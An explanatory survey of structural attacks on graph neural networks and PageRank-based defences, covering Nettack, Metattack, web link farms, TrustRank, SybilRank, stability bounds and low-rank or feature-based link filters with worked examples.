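# PageRank and node importance as a defence against structural attacks on graph learning

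## Graph learning, link attacks and PageRank

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as papers joined by citations, people by friendships, or bank accounts by payments. Graph neural networks (GNNs) are machine-learning models that compute a representation of each node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes them as the default choice for data with relational structure, in uses ranging from recommendation and traffic forecasting to fraud detection. Because GNNs rely on links, someone who can add or delete a few of them can change a model's output. One family of defences scores nodes or links by importance, most often with PageRank, the measure Google created to rank web pages, and gives the low-scoring ones less weight.

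### How a link enters a prediction

The usual test task is node classification. In Cora, a citation network used in nearly every study in this field, each node is a scientific paper, each link is a citation, and the features record which of 1,433 words occur in the paper. The task is to predict which of seven research topics each paper belongs to. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, but topic labels for only 20 papers per class, about 5% of the total. The model had to infer the other papers' topics from the words and citations. The model trains on the whole graph, including the papers it will later classify, so an attacker who alters the graph before training also alters the training data.

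Links help classify papers because papers tend to cite others on their own topic. This is an instance of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that used links classified 80% of nodes correctly, compared with 56% for a two-layer network that ignored them.

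The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the standard simple GNN. One layer replaces the vector h(v) of each node v by

h′(v) = σ( W · Σ h(u) / √((d(v) + 1)(d(u) + 1)) ),

where the sum runs over v itself and all its neighbours u, and d is the degree, the number of links a node has. W is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every node, and σ sets negative values to zero. Apart from W and σ, then, a layer takes a weighted average of the neighbourhood (the weights need not add up to exactly one). Two layers carry information across two links.

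A small example shows the effect of one false link in a GCN. Suppose a single feature is +1 for papers on one topic and −1 for papers on another, and take a +1 node with three +1 neighbours, each of which has three links. The node and its neighbours each have weight 1/4, so the weighted sum is 1. If an attacker links the node to a −1 node that has four links after the change, the sum falls to 0.67. If the node had started with only one of those neighbours, the same attack would have cut its sum from 0.85 to 0.36. In the first case, a −1 node with no other links would have reduced the sum further, to 0.55. This is because a GCN divides by the square root of the neighbour's degree, which gives a poorly connected neighbour more weight than a well-connected one, whereas a defence based on importance does the opposite.

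### Structural attacks

A structural attack adds or deletes links in a graph so that a model trained or run on the graph makes mistakes. The attacker's budget is the number of links they may change. Researchers usually state this budget as a share of all links for an attack on a whole graph, and often tie it to the node's degree for an attack on one node.

Attacks differ in timing and aim. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so that the model learns from corrupted data, while an evasion attack changes the graph after training. A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, and a global attack is meant to lower accuracy over all test nodes.

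The attacker's knowledge matters most when judging a defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses another model, usually an undefended GCN, to compute changes to the graph, then applies them to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence fully and searches for changes that get past it. Good results against transfer attacks may only mean that nobody has yet tried to design an attack to get past the defence. Current work still has this gap in testing. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks in more than 453,000 experiments, but excluded attacks designed to circumvent a defence's core mechanism.

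Three attacks recur throughout this literature. The oldest is Nettack, a targeted attack introduced by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. It trains a simplified GCN without the σ step as a stand-in for the real model. For each link it could add or delete, it calculates how far the change would move the target towards the highest-scoring wrong class. It makes the most damaging change and repeats until its budget runs out, rejecting any change that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, on a version of Cora, Nettack cut the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. Adding links to random nodes of other classes left it at 61%. When the attacker could alter only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, 67% of targets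 were still classified correctly. Nettack can alter words as well as links, so link changes alone may not account for the drop to 1%.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presents Metattack, a global poisoning attack. Poisoning is difficult because the damage shows only after the victim model has trained. Metattack therefore treats the graph as one more setting of the training procedure. It trains a stand-in model and differentiates the final error back through all the training steps to estimate how each possible link change would affect the trained model. It then makes the single most harmful change and repeats the process. The attacker needs the graph, the features and the known labels, but no access to the victim model.

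Zügner and Günnemann trained a GCN on the clean graph and ran it on a graph in which Metattack had changed a quarter of the links. Accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph reached only 0.52, even when run on the clean one. Metattack does its harm by disrupting training, so a filter applied only at prediction time would come too late.

The third attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted from attacks on image classifiers. A link is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it gradually, and Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes to choose from. PGD assigns every pair a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the attack flips that pair. It moves all these numbers a small step in the direction that hurts the model most. If their total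 exceeds the budget, it subtracts the same amount from each and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. After many rounds, it uses the numbers as probabilities to draw several random sets of links to flip, and keeps the most harmful set that fits the budget. Xu and colleagues wrote one version for a model with fixed weights and one for a model that retrains. Because PGD needs only a gradient through whatever it attacks, it is a natural basis for adaptive attacks on a defence whose score is differentiable.

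### How much harm an attack does

The figures that made the problem well known are now dated. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) poisoned Cora with Metattack and trained an undefended GCN on the poisoned graph. Its accuracy fell from 83.10% on the clean graph to 38.44% with 25% of the links perturbed. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), from the same laboratory, repeated the measurement in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* and found a smaller drop.

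| Accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora, by share of links changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, review of attacks and defences | 83.10 | 76.69 | 65.58 | 54.88 | 48.66 | 38.44 |
| Jin and colleagues, graph structure learning | 83.50 | 76.55 | 70.39 | 65.10 | 59.56 | 47.53 |

The two rows agree up to a 5% budget but differ by nine points at 25%, even though the dataset, attack and model have the same names. A gain of a few points over a baseline copied from another paper is therefore very weak evidence for a defence.

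The structure-learning paper also reports that a GCN with every link removed, using only word features, reached 62.12% on Cora. The ordinary GCN scored lower than that when a fifth of the links were perturbed. At high budgets, a filter therefore has to outperform the GCN without links as well as the undefended model.

In more recent measurements with a much smaller budget, Ngo and colleagues let the attacker change one link and targeted nodes that the model had classified correctly. On Cora, Nettack made a GCN misclassify about 30% of the targets when the link was changed after training, and 33% when the model was retrained on the altered graph. A crude baseline that picks links by degree and features, without using gradients, caused 13% and 15% to be misclassified. Ngo and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations often overstated how effective attacks were, largely because they tested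 too few high-degree nodes, whose classifications are harder to change. Undefended models are still vulnerable, but their vulnerability varies more across nodes than the older averages suggest.

### Degree, eigenvector centrality and PageRank

A centrality is any score of a node's importance in a graph. The simplest is degree. A node's degree share is its degree d(v) divided by the sum of all degrees, and it doesn't depend on which nodes are its neighbours.

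Eigenvector centrality counts a link for more when it comes from a node that itself scores highly. The score x(v) satisfies

x(v) = (1/λ) · Σ x(u),

with the sum over the neighbours u of v. The constant λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the table of zeros and ones that records which nodes have links.

PageRank changes this in two ways, and the easiest route to both is the one *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) takes, through an imaginary web surfer. At each step the surfer tosses a biased coin. With probability α they jump to a page chosen at random from all n pages; otherwise they follow a random link from the page they are on. The PageRank of a page is the share of time they spend there in the long run. For a graph whose links have no direction,

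PR(v) = α/n + (1 − α) · Σ PR(u)/d(u),

again summing over the neighbours of v. A node now divides its score among its links, so a hub with a thousand of them passes little along each. The jump adds a small constant income for every node, and it also stops the surfer from getting stuck in one part of the graph.

Personalised PageRank keeps the walk and changes the landing place: every jump returns to one chosen node s. Its formula is

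PPR(s, v) = α · [v = s] + (1 − α) · Σ PPR(s, u)/d(u),

where the bracket is 1 if v is s and 0 otherwise. *Personalized PageRank to a Target Node* (2013) describes the same quantity as a walk that starts at s and halts with probability α at each step, which makes it plain that the score measures closeness to s. A small α lets the walk wander far, and a large α keeps it near home. The two scores are closely related, since averaging the personalised scores over all starting nodes gives ordinary PageRank.

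From here on, α means the teleport probability, as it does in *Approximate Personalized PageRank on Dynamic Graphs* (2016). Many sources instead report the damping factor, 1 − α, which is the probability of following a link. Some of them, including *Centrality measures and thermodynamic formalism for complex networks* (2007) and *A Dynamical System for PageRank with Time-Dependent Teleportation* (2012), call that factor α. A damping factor of 0.85 is α = 0.15 here. Copying a setting from one paper into another's code without checking the convention can turn a walk that roams widely into one that hardly leaves its starting point.

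Sources also differ in how they handle nodes with no outgoing links, which the walker cannot leave. *Fully personalized PageRank and algebraic methods to distribute a random walker* (2025) describes the common remedy of sending the walker from such a node to others according to a fixed distribution. A connected undirected graph has no such nodes, but a defence that deletes links can create isolated nodes, and the choice of remedy then affects the scores.

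The smallest interesting example is a path of three nodes, a–b–c, with α = 0.15. By symmetry a and c have the same score; call it x, and call the score of the middle node y. Each end receives half of what b passes on, and b receives everything the two ends pass on:

x = 0.05 + 0.85 · y/2

y = 0.05 + 0.85 · 2x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.2775x = 0.07125, so x ≈ 0.257 and y ≈ 0.486. The PageRank scores are therefore about 0.257, 0.486 and 0.257. The degree shares are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. (Eigenvector centrality, scaled to add up to one, gives 0.293, 0.414 and 0.293.)

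PageRank's closeness to degree in the example has a general cause. When α is zero, the degree shares solve the PageRank equation exactly on any undirected graph. Each neighbour passes on its degree share divided by its degree, which is the same amount for every link, so a node's score is proportional to its number of links. When α is above zero, the jump pulls the scores a little towards equality. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) lists the closeness to degree among PageRank's downsides and notes that its extent depends on the teleport parameter. A defence that filters by global PageRank may therefore do little more than count links. In that case degree would work as well with much less computation, so a fair test has to include it for comparison.

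Personalised PageRank also reflects distance from the starting node. Started from a, it gives a, b and c scores of about 0.345, 0.459 and 0.195. The far end, c, now scores well below a, a difference no global measure could show on this path. But b scores higher than even the starting node, so degree still affects the scores.

### Why an inserted link should look unimportant

The defence relies on two observations about attackers. First, they mostly add links. In the review by Jin and colleagues, Metattack with a 25% budget on Cora added 981 links and deleted 287. Second, the added links mostly join nodes of different classes. In Zügner and Günnemann's experiments, such links made up 71% of all the changes Metattack made. A link of this kind tends to connect two regions of the graph that otherwise have few links between them. If genuine links sit inside tight groups and false ones run between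 groups, a random walker should reach a node's true neighbours by many routes and its false neighbours by only one.

In personalised PageRank, a walk from s reaches any direct neighbour on its first step and halts there with probability α(1 − α)/d(s), whether the link is genuine or false. Genuine neighbours can still score higher if walks also reach them by paths through shared neighbours. There is some evidence that false links have fewer such paths. On Cora, the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, fell from 0.238 to 0.194 as the Metattack budget rose to 25%. But 0.238 is already low. Many genuine citations also lack these paths, so a filter that removes links without them will remove those citations too.

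In the most direct early check, Zügner and Günnemann compared the links that Metattack inserted with the original ones on three measures: the degrees of the nodes at their ends, the distance between those nodes without the link, and edge betweenness, the share of shortest paths that run through a link. No measure clearly separated the two groups, though inserted links were slightly more likely to join nodes that had been far apart and had few links. This is partly because the attack is designed not to disturb the degree distribution. Zügner and Günnemann did not test PageRank, so the result does not settle whether it would help, but it should lower expectations for any score computed from links alone. Features gave a clearer signal in the work of both Jin groups, where most inserted links joined papers with very different words.

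The defender also has to compute the scores on a graph the attacker has already altered. On the three-node path, adding a link between a and c turns the path into a triangle and makes all three PageRank scores 1/3. How far an attacker can change a score in a large graph is an old question from web search, where people had a financial stake in the answer.

A defence can use a score in three ways. It can keep the important nodes and ignore or remove the rest. It can weight links, so that a suspicious link contributes less to the average in each GCN layer, or nothing if its weight falls below a cut-off. Or it can replace the immediate neighbourhood with a wider one, so that node v averages over every node u in proportion to PPR(v, u). Many nodes a few steps away then dilute the effect of a single false neighbour. The first two methods depend on the score distinguishing false links from genuine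 ones. The third can work without identifying any false links, provided that enough of the surrounding region has not been tampered with, but a false link can then also affect nodes that it could not reach in a two-layer GCN.

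## Web link farms and the stability of PageRank

Search engines were the first to face attackers who altered a graph to change its nodes' scores. Researchers at first thought PageRank was hard to manipulate, because it depends on links across the whole web and any one person controls few of them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, tested this on 31 million sites crawled by the search engine AltaVista. They sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 bands, each with 5% of the total score, and one of them examined a sample from each band by hand. Almost a fifth of the sampled sites in the second band, which ran from 87th to 751st place, were spam. The share reached half in the ninth and tenth bands.

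### How a link farm works

A link farm is a set of pages that someone creates to link to a target page. It exploits the random jump, which on a web of n pages gives even a page with no incoming links a score of α/n. A farm page that links only to the target passes it a fraction 1 − α of that score. With α = 0.15 and 100 such pages, the target's score is 1 + 0.85 · 100 = 86 times that of a page with no incoming links. If the target links back to the farm pages and to nothing else, the score circulates inside the farm, and the target reaches about 310 times the score of an unlinked page, or about 46 times the web's average.

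*Inside PageRank* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 2005) shows that in an isolated group of pages, the target page scores highest when every link in the group points to it. A search engine can easily spot that pattern, but the attacker doesn't need it. The target's score grows at least linearly with the number of farm pages, however they link to one another, provided that each also links to the target. In a web of n pages, an isolated farm of N pages holds at most N/n of all PageRank, however its pages link to one another, and can gain more only through links from outside.

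A farm's strength depends on how easily the attacker can create pages, which takes little effort or money on the web. In most attacks on graph models, the attacker can only change links between existing nodes, and so cannot gain PageRank by adding new ones.

### Starting from trusted nodes

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank as a remedy for link farms. It restricts random jumps to a small set of seed pages that a person has checked, so farm pages no longer gain score from jumps, and a farm that no outside page links to has a score of zero. A page's TrustRank score is the average of its personalised PageRank scores from each seed.

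Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted seed sites that led to much of the web through links, so they ran PageRank with all the links reversed. Many of the top-ranked sites turned out to be spam, including copies of a well-known web directory. The team dropped sites that no major directory listed, inspected the top 1,250 of the rest and kept 178, each run by an identifiable organisation.

Sorting the web again by TrustRank, into bands of the same sizes, left virtually no spam in the top five bands. Spam sites from the second PageRank band fell by seven bands on average. In the eleventh band, however, 31% of the sampled sites were spam. Another 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless they were seeds, whether or not they were honest. A defence that treats a low score as a sign of attack will likewise misjudge obscure but genuine nodes.

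TrustRank assumes that honest pages seldom link to dishonest ones. Spammers can get around this assumption by posting links on open message boards. They can also build what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of software documentation, with hidden links to spam. Honest sites link to the useful pages, which pass the score they receive on to the spam.

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, similarly assumed that fake accounts on social networks have few friendships with real ones. Their method, SybilRank, takes its name from the Sybil attack, in which one person runs many false identities. SybilRank also starts its walks from vetted seeds, but the walks never jump. Jumps to random accounts would add to the fakes' scores at every step, and jumps back to the seeds would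 favour any fakes near a seed.

SybilRank instead stops the walk after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts. Without jumps, the scores from a long walk would depend on degree alone, which would erase the advantage of starting from real accounts. A short walk spreads the score through the real accounts, but little of it reaches the fakes because few friendships connect the two groups. SybilRank then divides each score by the account's degree, which gives the real accounts nearly equal scores and most of the fakes lower ones. In a nine-account example, Cao and colleagues started with all the score on two real accounts. After four steps, every real account had more score per friendship than any fake, but this difference had disappeared by the time the walk converged, after more than 50 steps.

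Cao and colleagues also proved that if g friendships join fakes to real accounts at random, and a walk spreads through the real accounts in about log n steps, then the number of fakes that outrank real accounts is at most of order g log n. They tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user reports. The 90% figure measures precision at the bottom of the list and does not show how many fakes ranked higher. In a simulation with 5,000 fakes, 10,000 real Facebook users and 1,500 friendships between the two groups, a random real account outranked a random fake only 70% of the time.

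Fake accounts can befriend large numbers of real users through simple social engineering, according to *Integro*, a paper on a rival to SybilRank. The rival system predicts which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fakes and gives their links less weight before the walk begins. Boshmaf (2016) reported that it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a later system, tested on Facebook, that also uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from fake and real accounts. It could identify new fakes that had sent only a few requests. Both systems improved on earlier ones by using evidence about behaviour as well as links.

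Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* that the other assumption, that honest nodes form one well-connected region, often fails in practice. They study an attacker who adds a region of false nodes and connects it to at most b honest nodes through any number of links. The defender can check whether a chosen node is false. If the false region is a sizeable part of the graph, their algorithm finds it after roughly b/ε checks, ignoring logarithmic factors, with errors equal to a fraction ε of the region's size.

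The algorithm works only if every honest group of comparable size has far more than b neighbours outside the group, which is a form of vertex expansion. Otherwise, an honest community with few outside contacts could be mistaken for a false region. Some checks are unavoidable because the attacker can give the false region exactly the same shape as the honest graph, and then no score computed from links alone could identify the genuine half. The result is still far from a working filter, because the b it can tolerate shrinks with the sixth power of the permitted error.

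All these methods are designed to find untrustworthy nodes. Nettack and Metattack create no nodes, but add false citations between genuine papers. A list of trusted papers gives little protection against this, because both papers joined by a false citation may be on it. The defence then depends on how far a few false links can move the scores.

### A bound on the total change

*Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability* (Ng, Zheng and Jordan, 2001) proves that changing the outgoing links of a few low-scoring pages cannot change PageRank scores much in total. The proof follows two surfers, one on the old graph and one on the altered graph. Both start on the same page, drawn at random in proportion to the old PageRank scores. They always jump at the same moment to the same page. When they are together on an unaltered page, they also follow the same link. They can therefore separate only when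 leaving an altered page, and the next jump brings them back together.

Let S be the sum of the altered pages' old PageRank scores, and let p(t) be the probability that the surfers are apart after t steps. For them to be apart one step later, two things must happen. They must not jump, which has probability 1 − α, and they must either be apart already or be standing on an altered page. Hence

p(t + 1) ≤ (1 − α) · (p(t) + S).

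In the long run, p can be no larger than the value at which the two sides are equal, (1 − α)S/α. If the surfers are apart with probability at most p, the old and new scores differ by at most 2p in total, so

Σ |PR′(v) − PR(v)| ≤ (2(1 − α)/α) · S,

where PR′ is the score on the altered graph. Ng and colleagues stated the result with the looser factor 2/α, and Bianchini and colleagues later proved the version given here. With α = 0.15, the factor falls from 13.3 to 11.3.

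The jump makes the bound possible. Nielsen explains in *How changing the structure of the web changes PageRank* that each step multiplies the distance between any two starting distributions by at most 1 − α. With α = 0.01, the factor in the bound would be 198.

Scores without a jump can be much less stable. Ng and colleagues compared PageRank with HITS, which scores pages by the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the links. They describe a graph in which a single new link joins two groups of about 20 pages each. The merged group becomes the dominant community, and every page in the previously dominant community drops to a score of zero. Eigenvector centrality can shift in the same way when a graph has two nearly separate groups of similar strength.

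In five trials, Ng and colleagues also deleted a random 30% of the machine-learning papers in Cora. PageRank's top eight papers stayed in its top nine every time, while the paper that HITS had ranked fourth fell as low as 52nd. This is a mild test, however, because most papers have low scores and random deletions rarely remove the influential ones, whereas an attacker can choose what to change.

### One false link in a citation graph

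In *Analysis of Google's PageRank*, Ipsen (2005) derived a similar bound and concluded that PageRank is insensitive to such changes. That is true of the scores as a whole, but a filter depends on individual scores, often very low ones.

One common version of Cora ML, the machine-learning part of the Cora collection, is a citation graph with 5,069 links. Each link adds one to the degree of two papers, so the degrees sum to 10,138. A paper with two links has a degree share of 2/10,138, or about 0.0002. Assuming for now that PageRank equals degree share, if an attacker links two such papers, the links of both change, so S is about 0.0004. The scores together change by at most 11.3 times that, or about 0.0045, which is less than half a percent of their total of 1.

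But each of the two papers now has three links instead of two, so its degree share has risen by half. For a hub with 100 links, one more link raises the share by only 1%.

How closely PageRank follows degree can be worked out exactly. Let r(v) be a node's PageRank divided by its degree share, and let D be the average degree in the graph. Dividing the PageRank equation for an undirected graph by the degree share gives

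r(v) = α · D/d(v) + (1 − α) · (average of r over the neighbours of v).

In this graph D is about 4. If a two-link paper has neighbours with ratios near 1, its own ratio is about 0.15 · 2 + 0.85 = 1.15. The jump puts its PageRank about 15% above its degree share, which raises the bound from 0.0045 to about 0.005. A 100-link hub with similar neighbours would have a ratio of about 0.86. Because these corrections are modest, a new link still changes a low score by a large proportion and barely changes a high one.

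The bound is also loose for a single added link. When the surfers are both on a page that had d links and now has d + 1, they can make the same choice unless the second surfer takes the new link, which happens with probability 1/(d + 1). That page's contribution to the bound is multiplied by this probability. For the two papers in the example, again assuming PageRank equals degree share, the bound falls from 0.0045 to 0.0015. Even if the new link joins two hubs, the bound is only about 0.0022, because a hub's higher score is offset by the small fraction of its links that has changed. An attacker who rewires most of a hub's links can do much more damage, and some attackers do choose nodes by their centrality.

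Even a bound of 0.0015 is large compared with the scores of individual papers. The graph has about 2,500 papers, so the average score is 0.0004, and a low score could increase several times over within the bound. If a filter ignores papers below a cut-off between the typical scores for two links and three, the false link can itself lift both papers over the cut-off. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, note that finding the k incoming links that would raise a page's PageRank most is computationally hard. An attacker who only needs to clear a cut-off does not have to find the best links.

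### When the attacker rewires the target

The proof with two surfers also works for personalised PageRank from a node s. The bound is useful if the attacker can only alter nodes far from s. If those nodes together hold 0.001 of the personalised score, for example, the total change is at most 0.011.

It is no use when the attacker freely rewires s itself. Every jump lands on s, so its own score is at least α, and the bound is at least

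(2(1 − α)/α) · α = 2(1 − α) = 1.7.

But the bound rules nothing out, because two personalised score vectors for s can never differ by more than 1.7. Two sets of probabilities with no overlap differ by 2 in total, whereas both of these vectors assign at least 0.15 to s.

For a single added link, the sharper version gives some information, but it is weak for targets with few links. If s has two links, the limit is at least 1.7/3, or about 0.57, so much of the score could still change. If s has 100 links, the limit can be as low as 0.017. Targeted attacks often change the target's own links, so guaranteeing a single prediction requires something stronger, such as the exact worst-case computation that Bojchevski and Günnemann developed.

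### Scores on a graph that keeps changing

On a very large graph that changes all the time, the defender can save computation by storing a collection of random walks and estimating PageRank from how often they visit each node, instead of computing the scores exactly. When a link disappears, the defender only has to redraw the walks that used it. An attacker who can see the stored walks can exploit this, for example by deleting links that a walk uses until the redrawn walk goes where the attacker wants.

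A known countermeasure redraws each affected walk several times, at intervals that double. Haeupler and Paramonov (2026), in *Maintaining Random Assignments under Adversarial Dynamics*, found an attack that gets past it, which they call temporal selection. The attacker changes the graph so that one walk is likely to go to a chosen place, forces a redraw of that walk, and then repeats this for the next walk. Each draw is fair for the graph at that moment, but the walks as a whole no longer match the current graph.

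Haeupler and Paramonov proved this in a simpler setting, where each job goes to a random machine, much as a walk follows a random link. With n jobs, the attacker can raise the expected number on one machine to order √n, although a fresh random assignment would put only a constant number there. This disproved a guarantee that other researchers had published in 2022. The same attack works on random walks and can overload a chosen node or link, so the estimated PageRank could be badly wrong even if the exact score had barely changed.

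Their remedy is to redraw walks together, so that the stored walks date from only a few moments in the graph's history. This multiplies the number of redraws by a factor of order log n. With high probability, it also keeps the number of walks through any node within a factor of order log n of the upper bound for fresh draws. This guarantee is weak for a filter with a cut-off, because such a factor could exceed the 50% rise that one false link gives a two-link paper. On a graph as small as Cora, the defender can avoid the problem by recomputing the scores from scratch after every change.

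## Pruning links before training: low-rank filters and attribute-aware PageRank

A poisoning attack does its damage while the model trains, so the defender has to clean the graph before training. The simplest filters score every link and delete the low-scoring ones or reduce their weight. The defender then trains an ordinary GNN on the filtered graph. The scores can come from the pattern of links, the nodes' features, or both.

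### Keeping only the leading eigenvectors

SVD-GCN, which Negin Entezari and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses only the links. It relies on the fact that the adjacency matrix A of an undirected graph is a sum of layers, one for each eigenvector:

A(i, j) = Σ λₖ · vₖ(i) · vₖ(j).

Here vₖ is the k-th eigenvector, scaled to length one, and λₖ is its eigenvalue. SVD-GCN keeps the r layers whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute size, usually 50 of them, and discards the rest. An ordinary GCN then trains on the result, a low-rank approximation of the original matrix. (The name comes from singular value decomposition, a standard way to compute the layers. The singular values are the absolute sizes of the eigenvalues.)

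In a connected graph, the first eigenvector gives each node's eigenvector centrality. The first layer therefore weights each pair of nodes in proportion to the product of their centralities, so links between central nodes get more weight. The other leading layers tend to describe other well-connected parts of the graph.

Suppose a graph consists of a hub with nine neighbours that have no other links, and a separate pair of nodes linked only to each other. The hub and its neighbours produce two layers, with eigenvalues 3 and −3, and the pair produces two with eigenvalues 1 and −1. If the filter keeps two layers, it preserves all nine of the hub's links with weight 1 and removes the link between the pair.

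Nettack's false links tend to disappear in the same way. *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that Nettack and Metattack mainly enlarge the smallest singular values and hardly affect the largest. *TopFeaRe* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Metattack raises the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, although the singular values rose most in the middle of the range.

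This is probably partly because the GCN's formula gives more weight to poorly connected neighbours. An attack computed against a plain GCN can therefore be more effective if it uses such nodes, which barely appear in the leading eigenvectors.

### What the low-rank filter gained and lost

Deng and colleagues compared SVD-GCN with their own filter, GARNET, and with Pro-GNN, Jin and colleagues' structure-learning method. They used a version of Cora with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links. Nettack could change five links for each target, and Metattack could change 20% of all links.

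| Accuracy on Cora (%) | Nettack test, clean | Nettack test, attacked | Metattack test, clean | Metattack test, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 80.96 | 55.66 | 81.35 | 56.28 |
| SVD-GCN | 72.65 | 60.30 | 73.86 | 62.44 |
| Pro-GNN | 80.54 | 65.38 | 78.56 | 72.28 |
| GARNET | 81.08 | 67.04 | 79.64 | 73.89 |

SVD-GCN raised accuracy by about five or six points on the attacked graphs and lowered it by about eight on the clean ones. The filter kept only fifty layers, a small fraction of those in a graph of this size, and many of the layers it discarded describe genuine citations. When Deng and colleagues kept more layers, clean accuracy rose substantially. On PubMed, a larger citation graph, the filter raised accuracy under Nettack from 66.67% to 79.56% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

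The accuracy lost to low-rank filtering on Cora also varies between papers. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports 80.6% accuracy for SVD-GCN on clean Cora, almost seven points more than Deng and colleagues measured in their Metattack test. Accuracy falls to 78.4% when Metattack changes 5% of the links and to 71.5% when it changes 10%.

Jin and colleagues argued that a single round of preprocessing cannot recover the structure of a carefully poisoned graph, so their method, Pro-GNN, keeps revising the graph while the GCN trains. It favours a graph that has low rank and few links, stays close to the original and joins nodes with similar features. Pro-GNN beat SVD-GCN in all four columns of the table, but it has to repeat the decomposition throughout training. Both methods also produce dense matrices, with an entry for almost every pair of nodes,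 and ran out of memory on PubMed's 20,000 nodes in some of Deng and colleagues' tests.

### Filters that compare features

Jaccard-GCN, from 2019, compares the words in the two papers at the ends of each link instead of using eigenvectors. It divides the number of words the papers share by the number that occur in at least one of them, and deletes the link if this ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is no higher than a chosen cut-off. The method relies on homophily and on the observation that earlier attacks usually joined dissimilar nodes.

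Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, build a similar comparison into the GNN itself. Before each layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity s(u, v) between the current vectors of two linked nodes, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. If N of u's neighbours have non-zero similarity to u, neighbour v receives the weight

s(u, v) / Σ s(u, w) · N/(N + 1),

where the sum runs over all neighbours w of u. The node itself receives 1/(N + 1). GNNGuard then removes links that look especially suspicious. To stop the graph from changing abruptly between layers, it averages each new weight with the one from the previous layer.

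Suppose a node has three genuine neighbours with similarity 0.8 and one false neighbour with similarity 0.2. Each genuine neighbour gets a weight of about 0.25, the false one gets 0.06, and the node itself gets 0.20. If the attacker chooses a false neighbour with similarity 0.7, it gets a weight of 0.18 and each genuine neighbour gets 0.21, so the filter gives almost no protection.

Zhang and Zitnik reported that GNNGuard improved on earlier defences by 15.3%, which their abstract gives as an average and their introduction as a maximum. They also wrote that GNNGuard does not lower a model's accuracy. In *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, however, a GCN with GNNGuard reached only 77.5% accuracy on clean Cora, the lowest of the five defended GCNs compared. Its accuracy fell only to 74.7% when Metattack changed 10% of the links. Jaccard-GCN was more accurate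 on both the clean graph (80.9%) and the attacked one (76.7%).

### Seven defences against attacks made for them

All of these gains were measured against attacks that did not take the filter into account. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) tested defences against attacks that do take the defence into account. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. They chose these before running any experiments, to avoid picking defences that were easy to break.

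The seven methods were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector. GRAND trains on many randomly altered copies of the features. Soft-Median-GDC combines personalised PageRank with a robust average.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defence against global and targeted attacks, before and after training. They used two citation graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes and 3,668 links. They split each graph's nodes in five different ways, each time with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

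Global attacks could change up to 15% of all links. Targeted attacks could change up to twice as many links as the target had. Each split had 120 targets, 20 from each of six groups based on number of links. Nodes in the lowest group had one link, and those in the highest had 15 to 25.

They also tuned both the defences and the undefended GCN to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. Tuning mattered because some defences had performed badly with their published settings, and an untuned GCN would have been too easy to beat.

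For every budget, they recorded the accuracy left by the strongest attack they could find. They summarised the resulting curve with a measure called relative area under the curve (RAUC). It uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores all links, as its baseline. If c(b) is the model's accuracy when the attacker changes a share b of the links, and m is the MLP's accuracy, the area is

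∫ (c(b) − m) db,

taken from a budget of zero to the point where c(b) falls to m. Beyond that point the defender would do better to discard the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues rescaled the area so that the MLP scores 0% and a model with perfect accuracy scores 100%.

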